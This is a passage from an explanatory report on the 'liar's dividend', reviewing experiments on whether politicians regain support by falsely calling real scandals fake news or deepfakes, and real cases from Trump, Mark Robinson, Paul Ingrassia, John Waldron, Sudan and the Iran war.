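The two camps also disagree about whether experimental results apply to real scandals. A participant in an experiment may read one accusation and one reply, while a voter also hears from reporters, opponents and friends. Simon and Altay wrote in 2025 that systematic research had yet to show the excuse reshaping any major political narrative. But an official who keeps a job by casting doubt on one tape has benefited from the excuse even if it has no wider effect.

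Sceptics would expect the excuse to do badly in court, because judges can demand original files and question witnesses under oath. Dashti imagines a commander who faces a video of an unlawful order and says someone cloned the audio. Even if the judges reject the claim, it may give the commander's side "a public-facing vocabulary of denial" to use outside court.

Finally, they disagree about whether anyone can refute a false claim before it has had its effect. The claim about the crowd at Harris's rally was easy to refute because there were thousands of witnesses and many cameras. Fouts's first tape was harder because the analyst needed the complete original to settle the matter. When there is only one recording and its maker stays hidden, refuting the claim depends on what an examiner can learn from the file, and how quickly.

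## Does blaming AI win back public support?

Researchers can measure how much an excuse helps a politician by showing everyone the same scandal and randomly assigning which of the politician's replies each person reads. Any clear difference in how people then feel about the politician must come from the reply. Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments of this kind on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. These experiments remain the largest body of evidence on the liar's dividend, though only part of that evidence concerns AI.

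### How the American experiments worked

Schiff and colleagues used real scandals involving two Democrats and two Republicans, each of whom had said something insensitive or embarrassing on camera, mostly about race, gender or identity. To avoid influencing an election, they picked politicians who no longer held office and were not running for one. In pilot tests, participants found the four stories about equally embarrassing and thought someone could plausibly have faked them.

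Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds, while others read a transcript of it. They then saw either no reply from the politician or a reply that Schiff and colleagues had written. The politicians had never made these false claims, and the researchers told all participants so at the end.

In the "informational uncertainty" rebuttal, the politician calls the evidence false and says nobody can know what is true these days. Schiff and colleagues based it on remarks such as Alfonso Dastis's about old photographs from Catalonia and Syrian president Bashar al-Assad's reply to an Amnesty International report: "You can forge anything these days." They expected it to work best on people in the political middle, who may want the truth but not know which source to believe.

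In the "oppositional rallying" rebuttal, the politician blames enemies for the story. Schiff and colleagues modeled it on Jim Fouts's complaints about his opponents and a tweet in which Donald Trump accused the media and the Democrats of trying to "inflame the CoronaVirus situation". They expected it to appeal most to the politician's own party.

| Date | Participants | Form of the scandal | Replies compared |
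| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |
| Spring 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence and uncertainty, then silence and rallying for a second scandal |
| October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Apology, plain denial, uncertainty |
| November 2022, repeat of February 2021 | 4,432 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |
| November 2022, on belief | 2,838 | Text | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |

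The politician alleged a deepfake only when the scandal was on video, and called the story false and misleading when it was in writing. The results for written scandals therefore concern the older excuse of fake news, and we can learn little from them about what a person gains by blaming AI in particular. Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, a summary for policymakers, describes the excuse as a claim of fake news.

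### Written scandals

Participants indicated on a five-point scale whether they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them and donate money. Schiff and colleagues combined the four answers into one index and expressed changes in it in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

Averaged over the four experiments that included silence as a response, the uncertainty rebuttal raised support by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the rallying rebuttal raised it by 0.21. A gain of 0.2 would move someone from the median level of support to about the 58th percentile. By the usual conventions of political psychology, this is a medium-sized effect for a single short statement.

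The results varied somewhat between experiments. In spring 2021 the uncertainty rebuttal gained only 0.08, which was borderline for statistical significance, the conventional test of whether a result is too large to attribute to chance. It gained 0.24 in the November 2022 repeat.

In one experiment that Schiff and colleagues describe in a Brookings article, 44 percent of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply disagreed that they would support the politician, compared with between 32 and 34 percent of those who saw either rebuttal. This drop of about ten points doesn't mean the politician won the votes of one person in ten, because someone who moves from "disagree" to the middle of the scale no longer objects but doesn't express support either.

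Both rebuttals also worked outside the politician's own party. The rallying rebuttal raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of that party and by 0.17 among members of the opposing party, even though the politician had just attacked their side. Independents responded no more strongly to the uncertainty rebuttal than the politician's own party did, although Schiff and colleagues had expected them to be the most susceptible to it.

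But these groups started from very different positions. On average, members of the politician's party moved from neutral to mildly supportive, while members of the other party moved from strongly opposed to opposed. People who still oppose a politician seldom vote for them, so most of the votes at stake were probably in the politician's own party. The sceptics were therefore partly right that the excuse works best on existing supporters. It probably gained the politician more votes from them, but it swayed nearly everyone a little.

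### Scandals on video

Only the video results bear directly on blaming AI, and they are much weaker. In February 2021, neither rebuttal produced a significant gain in support among participants who had watched the politician make the remark. In November 2022, the uncertainty rebuttal again produced no significant gain, but the rallying rebuttal raised support significantly, by 0.14 standard deviations.

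One success in four tests could be luck. If deepfake claims never worked, four independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would still have a 19 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. But the February 2021 experiment had only about 420 people in each of its three video groups, which implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.14 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a gain as small as the one in 2022. The evidence fits a small gain from the rallying rebuttal against video about as well as it fits no gain.

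Schiff and colleagues consider several reasons why the two experiments might differ. The second took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and it recruited people through a different company. People had also become more familiar with deepfakes. The share of participants who had not heard of software that produces fake video fell from 22 percent in February 2021 to 8 percent in November 2022.

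The change in awareness offers a rough test of Chesney and Citron's idea that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes. If growing awareness were the main cause of the 2022 result, the uncertainty rebuttal should have benefited most, because it relies on people knowing that anything can be faked. But it did not significantly raise support against video evidence in either year. The reply that worked also attacked the politician's enemies. These results don't support Chesney and Citron's idea, but they can't refute it either, because they cover only two points in time and different participants.

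People's trust in what they see may not be the only reason for the gap between text and video. A reader can believe that a written story is false by supposing only that a reporter got something wrong or left something out, but to believe that a video is a deepfake, a viewer has to suppose that somebody deliberately made one. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in the replies may account for part of the gap. Forging a video took more effort in 2021 than it does now, so a viewer today may find it much easier to believe that somebody did.

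### Whether people believe the excuse

A politician could gain support because people doubt that the scandal happened, or because they like how the politician fought back. To find out which, Schiff and colleagues asked participants in three of their experiments whether they believed "the story about the politician". The rebuttals made no significant difference to the answers.

The question was flawed, however, because people who had just read a rebuttal may have taken "the story" to include the rebuttal. In the last experiment, Schiff and colleagues instead quoted the offensive words and asked whether the politician "really said" them. Of the participants who saw no reply, 44 percent agreed, compared with 36 percent of those who saw the uncertainty rebuttal and 35 percent of those who saw the rallying rebuttal. More people also chose the middle of the scale after either rebuttal.

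The excuse reduced belief by eight or nine percentage points. The rallying rebuttal reduced it as much as the uncertainty rebuttal did, although only the uncertainty rebuttal centred on an argument about evidence. Even with no denial attached, fewer than half of the people who read a true report said they believed it.

This result is less secure than the gain in support. It comes from a single experiment, and Schiff and colleagues had planned to compare each person's belief before and after the rebuttal. They switched to the simpler question because they thought it was clearer. They also found that people who believed the rebuttal tended to support the politician more, with a correlation of 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. Believing the excuse may increase support, or people who already like a politician may be more willing to believe the excuse.

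Politicians may gain some support whether or not voters believe the denial. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a politician who calls a story misinformation may look strong, or may seem to share voters' dislike of the mainstream media. Proof that the remark was real would not necessarily cancel the benefit among voters who respond in these ways.

A Dutch experiment found the reverse pattern. People doubted a video more, but their political opinions stayed the same. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 people a real video of the EU politician Frans Timmermans speaking about the European Green Deal, a package of climate policies. Some then read an invented fact-check, which said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that it was a deepfake in which the "climate lobby" had used AI to put words in Timmermans's mouth.

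In a preliminary test on 108 people, participants who saw no fact-check rated the video's credibility 4.37 out of 7 on average. Those who read that it contained errors rated it 3.84, and those who read that it was a deepfake rated it 3.78. The main experiment confirmed that both accusations lowered the video's credibility by similar amounts, and its credibility was still lower three days later. Support for the Green Deal did not change significantly.

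People found the deepfake accusation less credible than the accusation of error, yet it harmed the video about as much, so an accusation can apparently make people less sure without convincing them. The damage was greatest among people who thought climate change was urgent, even though they had the most reason to defend the video. Hameleers and Marquart had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people who care about an issue may be more open to what looks like a correction.

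The experiment provides limited evidence about liars, for two reasons. First, the groups varied a good deal by chance. Two control groups gave significantly different ratings even though they had seen exactly the same material up to that point, and the deepfake group scored significantly below only two of the three control groups. Second, the accusation came from a supposedly neutral fact-checker, not from a politician trying to escape blame. An accused politician has an obvious motive to lie, so the same words would probably carry less weight coming from one.

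Viewers usually can't resolve such doubts by watching more closely. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports an experiment in which participants watched four real videos and one deepfake. Of those warned beforehand that at least one was fake, only 21.6 percent identified the deepfake alone, and nearly half said that more than one video was fake. That warning was true, but a politician who says that "anything can be faked" gives a similar one, and the audience is no better equipped to tell which videos are real.

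### An apology or a plain denial

In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues compared the uncertainty rebuttal with an apology and a plain denial, all in response to written scandals. They took the apology from what one of the four politicians, the Democratic congressman John Murtha, had actually said about his own remark. The denial was a flat statement of the kind Bill Clinton made famous.

The uncertainty rebuttal earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. The plain denial did not do significantly better than the apology. Alleging misinformation earned only 0.06 more than simply denying, which was not a significant difference. The figures that Schiff and colleagues report imply a margin of error of about 0.09 either way on that difference, so the true advantage could be as high as 0.15, or there could be none.

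This is compatible with the sceptics' prediction that an allegation of fakery works about as well as a plain denial. But Schiff and colleagues point out that fear of misinformation may now make all denials more believable, including plain ones. In that case liars would be better off than they were a generation ago, even though the two replies work equally well. An experiment run at a single time can't detect such a change.

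The uncertainty rebuttal reduced belief in the scandal slightly more than the plain denial did, but the difference of 0.08 standard deviations narrowly missed statistical significance. Nobody has yet shown that the allegation adds anything to a denial, though it is reasonable to guess that it adds a little. Here too, the allegation was of false reporting, not of AI.

### A deepfake claim against an apology

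Grohmann and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that falsely calling a video a deepfake doesn't win back support. Participants had found half of Schiff and colleagues' clips somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe things they have seen or heard before. Deepfakes had also improved and were often in the news. At the beginning of 2024, Grohmann and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in Germany with footage of two American state politicians whom their participants were unlikely to know.

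One was Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, and the other was Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Both slur their words and pause during a speech. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake, in the style of the uncertainty rebuttal, or apologised. Of the 226 people who finished, Grohmann and colleagues excluded 44 for careless answers. The remaining 182 were mostly students, with an average age of about 30.

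Participants rated the politician's leadership on five traits, such as competence and reliability. They then judged whether the video was "technically manipulated" on a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Phelan, deepfake claim | Phelan, apology | Comey, deepfake claim | Comey, apology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership ability | 4.39 | 2.97 | 4.07 | 3.01 |
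| Video manipulated | 5.21 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 3.32 |

Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on average than those who read the apology. That is roughly one standard deviation, so a typical person who read the claim rated the politician higher than about 85 percent of those who read the apology did. Even with only 182 participants, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

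The claim also made people more suspicious of the video, though it left many unsure rather than convinced. After Comey's deepfake claim, the average was barely above "undecided". People who read Phelan's apology were also undecided on average, which is more surprising because an apology makes little sense if the video is fake. Participants had read a definition of deepfakes just before answering, which may have made all of them warier. Slurred speech is also easy to fake without AI, since slowing a recording can make a sober person sound drunk.

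Grohmann and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gain came from doubts about the video. This method divides an effect into the part that passes through some intermediate step and the part that doesn't. Reading the deepfake claim instead of the apology raised the "manipulated" rating by 0.94 points. Each additional point on that rating went with 0.22 more points for leadership. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

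0.94 × 0.22 ≈ 0.2 points, out of a total effect of 1.22

Doubts about the video account for only about a sixth of the effect, although the indirect effect was statistically significant and Grohmann and colleagues write that these doubts "explained the effect". The apology is the obvious candidate for the rest. A politician who admits to being drunk at work is also admitting to being unreliable, and reliability was one of the five traits that participants rated.

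Even the one-sixth figure is uncertain, because people were randomly assigned to read the deepfake claim but not to become suspicious of the video. Those who came to like the politician may have been more inclined to think the video was fake, which would produce the same pattern.

### Why both results can be right

Most of the apparent conflict between the two teams' video results disappears once the comparisons are written out:

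gain over an apology = gain over silence + (support after silence − support after an apology)

Three of Schiff and colleagues' four video tests suggest that blaming a deepfake wins a politician no more support than saying nothing. Even so, a politician who blames a deepfake will keep far more support than one who apologises if apologising loses a lot of support. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so they couldn't separate the support gained by lying from the support lost by confessing. They recommend adding such a group in future studies.

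The same problem affects the finding about suspicion. An apology confirms that the video is real, so it may have lowered the "manipulated" ratings below what they would have been with no statement. The gap between the groups shows that the two statements had different effects, but not how many people the deepfake claim persuaded to doubt the video.

The choice of comparison can't be the whole explanation, though. Schiff and colleagues also tested an apology in October 2021, and the uncertainty rebuttal beat it by only 0.10 standard deviations, about a tenth of the German gap. In their experiments the same rebuttal beat silence by 0.17, which suggests that apologising worked slightly better than staying silent, if results from different groups of people are comparable.

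The type of scandal probably matters a great deal. A politician who apologises for an offensive remark may seem decent, and voters who agreed with the remark may not mind it anyway. But apologising for being drunk in the legislature concedes the accusers' point about fitness for the job. The teams' different outcome measures would magnify this difference. Grohmann and colleagues asked about competence and reliability, while Schiff and colleagues asked about votes and donations, which depend heavily on party.

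The participants differed too. Many of the Americans had party loyalties and may have remembered the politician. The Germans knew almost nothing about Phelan or Comey beyond a few seconds of slurred speech and one statement, so they had little to weigh against that statement. Real voters are usually more like the Americans, so the German result applies better to obscure candidates than to famous ones.

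Taken together, the experiments cover only some of the comparisons that matter.

| A false claim compared with | Written scandal | Scandal on video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | Gains of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations (Schiff and colleagues) | One significant gain in four tests, of 0.14 (Schiff and colleagues) |
| Apology | Gain of 0.10 (Schiff and colleagues) | Gain of about 1 standard deviation in leadership ratings (Grohmann and colleagues) |
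| Plain denial | Gain of 0.06, not significant (Schiff and colleagues) | None of these experiments |

### Trust in the media

Schiff and colleagues had also expected false claims of misinformation to damage trust in the media as a whole. They found no significant effect in any of the four experiments that compared the rebuttals with silence. Trust was already low. Between 23 and 33 percent of participants who saw no reply said they trusted the media.

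In October 2021, trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty rebuttal than after an apology, and 0.09 lower after a plain denial. Since neither figure is a comparison with silence, the most likely explanation is that apologies raised trust, because reporters look more reliable when a politician admits that their story is true.

Grohmann and colleagues found no significant effect on media trust either. In their experiment, people who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media slightly less, but distrustful people may be quicker to suspect a fake.

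These results count against the idea that each false claim noticeably erodes trust. They don't show whether years of disputes over recordings would cause the slower damage that Regina Rini expects, because no participant saw more than a couple of claims. Trust in the media is also different from trust in recordings, so a person could lose faith in doorbell footage without trusting newspapers any less.

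### A real audience in Sudan

Experiments leave out the public reaction to a real denial. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied one such reaction. In June 2023, somebody leaked a recording of the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol talking with two other men about the country's 2018 revolution and its leading figures. In July, Ardol blamed AI in a statement on X, arguing that samples of the men's voices were easy to find. According to Mohamed, later investigations proved the recording authentic.

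Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked replies. About 91 percent expressed distrust of Ardol's statement, and only two people accepted it. The most common reason for distrust was that the conversation, with its overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang, was too complicated for AI to have made. Others told Ardol to take responsibility, and some thought he was too unimportant for anyone to bother faking.

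The replies can't show what most people believed. People who reply to politicians on X are often already hostile, and ranking replies by likes favours the dominant opinion there. No comparison group saw a different response from Ardol, so blaming AI may have gained or lost Ardol support. The case does show that falsely blaming AI can draw open ridicule, which participants in a survey experiment never see. Someone who has just read many mocking comments may find the excuse much less persuasive than someone who reads it alone.

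The commenters' main argument is also weaker now. One of them wrote that overlapping voices would be hard for AI "at this stage", which was reasonable in 2023. As voice cloning improves, listeners lose this reason to reject the excuse and have to rely on other evidence, such as what they know about the speaker.

Many people in Sudan accepted a different false allegation about AI. Early in the war that began in April 2023, supporters of the Sudanese army claimed that the rival commander, known as Hemedti, was dead and that videos of him alive were fake. Mohamed cites a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports in which 378 people had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing of his death. Just over half believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure.

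Hemedti's enemies made that allegation, so they weren't falsely blaming AI for their own words or actions. But it suggests that people's wishes matter at least as much as the quality of the technology. Mohamed argues that many Sudanese wanted Hemedti dead, either as punishment or because they hoped his death would end the war. Hardly anyone who replied to Ardol seems to have wanted him to be innocent.

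### An experiment that would settle the question

All the experiments on false claims described above predate the 2025 release of video generators such as Veo 3 and Sora 2, so their results may understate how much public support people can win back today by blaming AI.

A better experiment would show people authentic, unfamiliar video of a politician doing something embarrassing, then give them one of four replies, which would be silence, a plain denial, an apology or a claim that AI made the video. Comparing the AI claim with silence would show whether the lie wins back any support. Comparing the apology with silence would show how much of the German result came from support lost by confessing. Comparing the AI claim with the plain denial would show whether blaming AI has any effect beyond that of denying.

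Schiff and colleagues found only one case in which a reply worked against video, and that reply both alleged a deepfake and attacked the politician's enemies. A plain denial with the same attack might have worked equally well. So if a study compares an AI claim that blames opponents with a plain denial, the denial should blame them in the same words.

The experiment would also have to be large, because finding no difference in a small one would be weak evidence that none exists. If the advantage over a plain denial is 0.06 standard deviations, researchers would need about 4,400 people per reply for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With four replies, that is more people than Schiff and colleagues recruited for all five of their experiments. If the advantage is 0.14, about 800 people per reply would be enough.

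Researchers should ask participants whether they believe the politician did what the video shows, and separately whether they would vote for the politician, because one answer can change without the other. They should use several kinds of scandal, since apologising for drunkenness seems to lose more support than apologising for a remark. They should also question participants again some weeks later, after some have seen a fact-check or heard the same politician blame AI a second time. Grohmann and colleagues raise the possibility that repeated claims eventually stop working and start to count against the speaker.

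## What happened when politicians and governments blamed AI

Real scandals show who checks a politician's claim that AI was to blame, how long the checking takes and what happens to the politician afterwards. They can't show how much the excuse helped, as an experiment can, because nobody knows how the politician would have fared by apologising or keeping quiet. Donald Trump appears in several of the best-documented cases, partly because fact-checkers follow him more closely than they follow almost anybody else.

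### Three claims by Donald Trump

In December 2023 Fox News ran an attack ad by the Lincoln Project, a political action committee that moderate Republicans formed to oppose Trump. The ad showed Trump struggling to pronounce "anonymous" in Montana and calling the California town of Paradise "Pleasure". Trump wrote on his platform Truth Social that the group was using AI "to make me look as bad and pathetic as Crooked Joe Biden". A Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal in January 2024 pointed out that both stumbles happened in 2018 in front of independent observers and that the press covered them widely at the time.

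Trump's 2023 claim that the Lincoln Project had used AI to fake a clip was false, because news broadcasts had shown the clip five years earlier. The Lincoln Project quickly denied the charge, and anyone could confirm the denial with an online search. Trump faced no visible consequences and went on to win his party's nomination and then the presidency.

A few weeks after the ad, Trump made a similar claim that was true. The actor Mark Ruffalo had posted images of Trump with teenage girls, saying they showed him on a plane owned by the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Trump objected, "This is A.I.", and Ruffalo apologised. A voter who had decided after the ad to ignore everything Trump said about AI would have wrongly dismissed this claim.

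Others had claimed online that AI produced the crowd at Kamala Harris's rally near Detroit on August 7, 2024, before Trump repeated it. PolitiFact (2024) found the claim in a post from 4:46 p.m. on August 10, which the commentator Dinesh D'Souza amplified shortly after 6 p.m. Trump repeated it the next day, writing, "There was nobody at the plane", according to FOX 2 Detroit, which had streamed the rally. CBS News' *Trump falsely claims Harris campaign used AI to fake crowd in Detroit* cites local reporters' estimate of 15,000 people and similar photographs by Reuters and Getty Images. By August 12, Czopek (2024), in *Donald Trump is wrong*, had reported that an expert examined the photo and found no sign of AI or manipulation.

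A complete rebuttal was therefore available within a day. Trump still carried Michigan that November. The claim may have lost or gained him some votes, but the election involved too many other issues to tell which.

Trump's third claim was about a video that an Instagram account posted on September 1, 2025. It showed someone putting a foot out onto a second-floor windowsill of the White House and throwing down a black bag. A White House official told reporters that the person was "a contractor who was doing regular maintenance while the President was gone". Hours later, Trump said that the windows are armoured and don't open, so the video was "probably AI-generated" (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). He then said, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame ...", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

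This claim also counts as shown to be false, though the evidence is weaker than for the ad. The evidence is an explanation that an unnamed official gave to several news outlets. Randy Fine later disputed what his office had confirmed about the doorbell video, but nobody at the White House seems to have retracted the explanation about the contractor. Trump had spent the weekend at his golf club in Virginia and may not have known about the work. He also had almost nothing to gain, since the footage was odd but hardly scandalous.

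His remark about blaming AI is a clear description of the liar's dividend by a head of government, though it sounds like a joke and it would be unfair to treat it as a plan. If he calls a damaging video fake in future, anyone can quote the remark back at him.

### Two excuses for written words

Mark Robinson, the North Carolina candidate whom CNN linked in September 2024 to posts on a pornography forum, kept up his denial for much longer. The posts dated from 2008 to 2012 and came from an account called "minisoldr". According to CBS News, the account's profile gave the name "mark robinson", the user's biographical details matched Robinson's, and the email address was his. A forger would have had to plant all of this years before Robinson was a candidate, or break into the site and backdate it.

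Robinson's remarks about AI were less direct than the headlines suggested. He complained of "over $1 million spent on me through AI by a billionaire's son" and added that what people can do with the internet now is incredible. INDY Week reports that Todd Stiefel, a pharmaceutical heir, did pay for a $1 million campaign of parody ads in which an AI-generated Robinson recites real and exaggerated quotations. The ad opens with a notice that its makers used AI. Stiefel replied that nobody has the technology "to send a Terminator back in time" to write forum posts.

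Robinson took a true statement about one set of AI fakes and let listeners apply it to unrelated posts. Alfonso Dastis had done much the same with the old photographs from Catalonia. In WCNC's *Mark Robinson blames AI for posts in scathing report*, technology executive Ron Pierce points out that anyone can change the date on a screenshot, but changing it on the forum would require access to the site's systems.

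When Robinson's lawsuit blamed hackers instead, CNN's lawyers told a federal court that the series of events this required was "ridiculous" (Fortune, 2024). He dropped the suit after leaving office, and in March 2026 he told a podcast that he had lied about the report because it was "the most expedient thing to do". But Steck and Kaczynski note in *Mark Robinson admits 'I lied' about CNN story* that he still suggests some of the posts weren't his, without saying which. His blanket denial has been shown to be false, but the authorship of particular posts is still disputed, with CNN's evidence against him.

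Robinson's admission came eighteen months after his denial and sixteen months after the election, too late to affect the vote. He had lost by more than 14 points, and his staff had left. Carolina Journal reports that Democrats moved over $4 million out of the governor's race once they decided their candidate no longer needed it. The posts caused this damage, and it is impossible to say whether the denial reduced or worsened it. Asked whether he would tell the truth if he could go back, Robinson said he would "do the exact same thing".

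Paul Ingrassia's case was over within two days. Trump had nominated him to run the Office of Special Counsel, which protects government whistleblowers. On October 20, 2025, Politico published messages from a group chat in which Ingrassia apparently wrote that he had "a Nazi streak" and that the Martin Luther King holiday belonged in hell. His lawyer, Edward Paltzik, had first told Politico that the messages, if authentic, read as satirical humour. Days later he wrote that "in this age of AI" it is extremely difficult to authenticate leaked messages, which could be false, doctored or missing context. "We do not concede the authenticity of any of these purported messages," he added, according to TheWrap's *Racist, Antisemitic Texts Threaten to Tank Trump's 'Nazi Streak' Watchdog Nominee*.

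Ingrassia's lawyer, Paltzik, mentioned AI but never said that it wrote anything, so there is no definite claim to refute. Authentication is also easier than he made out, because the other members of a group chat can confirm its messages. Politico confirmed this chat with two of its six members, according to ArcaMax. That is good evidence, and Paltzik offered none in reply. The case should still be classed as disputed, because nobody on Ingrassia's side has admitted that the messages are real and no outside examiner has reported on the phones.

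The excuse did not save Ingrassia's nomination. Several Republican senators said they would vote no, and he withdrew the day after publication, saying he did not have enough Republican votes (Kim and Freking, 2025, *Trump nominee embroiled in Nazi text message controversy withdraws*). He did not repeat the suggestion that the messages were fake. By November he was deputy general counsel of another federal agency, according to Maher's *Ingrassia serving in new role in Trump administration*.

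Like Robinson, Paltzik changed his explanation, in his case from satire to AI. Someone who knows he never wrote a message will normally say so at once, so a first reply of "it was a joke" makes a later "it may be AI" less believable. Lawyers are a partial exception, because they are trained to keep every defence open.

### Recordings that nobody has settled

In April 2023 somebody leaked a 26-second recording in which a minister in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu appears to accuse his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. He called it "machine generated". Late that year a grainy video appeared of a politician from Taiwan's ruling party entering a hotel with a woman. Commentators and other politicians, but not the man himself, quickly said that AI had made it. The Sun Journal reported in January 2024 that experts were unsure about the recording and that the origin of the video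 was still unclear.

Nine months of uncertainty about the Indian recording helps an accused politician more than any of Trump's claims could have. If the recording is genuine, the minister escaped proof for that long, but if it is fake, he spent those months under a false suspicion he couldn't disprove. Experts could not tell the public which was true. Specialists have had similar trouble with audio attributed to the Michigan state senator Jeremy Moss, according to Jewish World Review.

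On June 27, 2025, the day before Oklahoma's Democrats met to choose a new chair, about 100 party members, delegates and donors got an anonymous text message with audio of John Waldron, one of the candidates. In it he seemed to insult two prominent Black Democrats, the outgoing chair and the mayor of Tulsa, as The Lost Ogle's *Robo Fail* (2025) describes. The Black Wall Street Times (2025) reported the audio as a leak, then retracted the story in full and called the audio an AI deepfake.

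The evidence behind the retraction is moderate, although the retraction sounds conclusive. The outlet ran the audio through Resemble.ai, a detector whose maker claims over 90 percent accuracy, and the detector classified it as artificial with high confidence. If the detector catches nine in ten fakes and wrongly flags one in ten genuine recordings, the likelihood ratio is 9. Someone who initially thought the recording was equally likely to be real or fake should then still see a 10 percent chance that it is real.

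The outlet's own listening test adds little to this. Its analysts judged all three clips to be synthetic, although they heard natural pacing and breathing in two and neither in the third, so breathing did not help them distinguish real speech from fake.

Other evidence supports the detector's result. An anonymous sender timed the message for the eve of the vote, and Waldron told Boblitt that the audio was "of terrible quality" (*New Oklahoma Democratic Party Chair Waldron discusses AI controversy and party plans*, 2025). The outgoing chair, whom the voice had insulted, accepted that Waldron would not say such things. But a person leaking a genuine recording might also stay anonymous and choose the same day. Nobody has confessed to making the clips or produced the voice samples used to make them. The case is disputed, but Waldron's denial is probably true.

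He won the chair in the first round with 57 percent of the vote. He resigned that December. According to Public Radio Tulsa's *Former Oklahoma Democratic Party chair confirms resignation came after AI kissing video* (2026), he later confirmed that he resigned after using AI to make a video of himself kissing a potential candidate, which he said he sent to her by accident. The video has no bearing on who made the audio in June.

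The Waldron case should worry journalists because it could have gone the same way if the recording had been genuine. A detector that wrongly flags one real recording in ten could have flagged this one. The outlet would then have published the same apology, and delegates would have voted believing that a guilty man was the victim of a smear.

### The war with Iran

Governments at war have more to deny than candidates do, and outsiders find their denials harder to check. On March 15, 2026, about two weeks after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Trump accused the Iranians of using AI as a "disinformation weapon". *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report, covers the three examples he gave.

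Trump's first claim was that Iran had faked a successful attack on an American aircraft carrier, the USS Abraham Lincoln. This was fairly well supported. Iranian state media had claimed a strike, and Tuquero (2026) cites an earlier PolitiFact check which found that videos supposedly showing a missile hitting the carrier did not show that. This finding doesn't establish that AI made the videos, since old or mislabelled footage can also mislead people.

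He also wrongly said that the "kamikaze boats" Iran had shown do not exist. Reuters had verified images filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra in which Iranian boats loaded with explosives appear to attack two fuel tankers. At least one crew member died.

Finally, Trump said that images of 250,000 people rallying for the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, were "totally AI generated" and that the rally "never took place". Reuters and many other outlets had published photographs of crowds in Tehran after Khamenei's appointment, so Khamenei's supporters certainly gathered. But a brief search by Reuters found no Western report giving the figure of 250,000, and Trump did not say which images he meant. Some picture of a larger crowd may well have been fake, and that part of the claim is disputed.

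All three examples concern what Iran did, so strictly speaking none of them is a false AI claim. They matter because Trump combined them, and a listener who looks up the carrier and finds that he had a point may then trust him about the boats. Fact-checkers had to check each one separately, while journalists covering the war faced threats. Trump wrote that publications which spread the carrier story should face treason charges. The day before, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission had threatened to take licences from broadcasters who did not "correct course".

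### The school in Minab

Trump's later suggestion about the bombing of a school fits the definition if American forces carried out the strike. On February 28, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials said more than 160 people died, most of them pupils.

Trump first blamed Iran rather than AI, telling reporters on March 7 that "it was done by Iran." By then Reuters had reported that American military investigators thought U.S. forces were probably responsible. FactCheck.org's *Without Providing Evidence, Trump Pins School Bombing on Iran* adds that officials told three other news organisations the same, and that according to CBS News the attackers may have relied on old intelligence that still showed the site as part of a naval base.

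On March 8 an Iranian news agency released a video of a missile landing nearby. The agency was a poor source because it is close to one of the warring governments, so the investigative group Bellingcat checked the footage before relying on it. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe, 2026) describes the steps. The researchers matched trees, walls, power poles and cables in the video to satellite images, which established where the camera was pointing, and used the shadows to work out the time of day. Finally, they looked for signs of AI or other tampering and found none.

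The missile was a Tomahawk, and the United States was the only country in the war known to have any. The video shows it hitting ground next to the school, not the school itself, so Bellingcat had to infer that one attack struck both. The New York Times separately found a US Defense Department code on missile fragments in pictures from the site. No independent agency had reached the school by then, and one munitions specialist said someone would need to inspect the remains directly.

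Trump responded that Tomahawks are "very generic" and that Iran has some too. There is no evidence that Iran has any. In June he said it might never be known who was at fault. By then the Pentagon had raised the level of its inquiry but had not acknowledged any findings, according to Pamuk and Singh (2026), in *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*. In July he told Fox News, "I don't think anybody will ever be able to say what happened there", as quoted by DeCamp (2026), in *Trump Still Won't Admit the US Is Responsible*.

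Trump brought AI into his account only at this point, more than four months after the strike. Reports differ on how firmly he put it. *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026) reports in its headline that he said the evidence is "AI". OECD's *Trump Claims AI-Generated Images May Fabricate Evidence of Minab School Attack* reports that he suggested images may have been made with it. It is safer to judge him by the weaker version.

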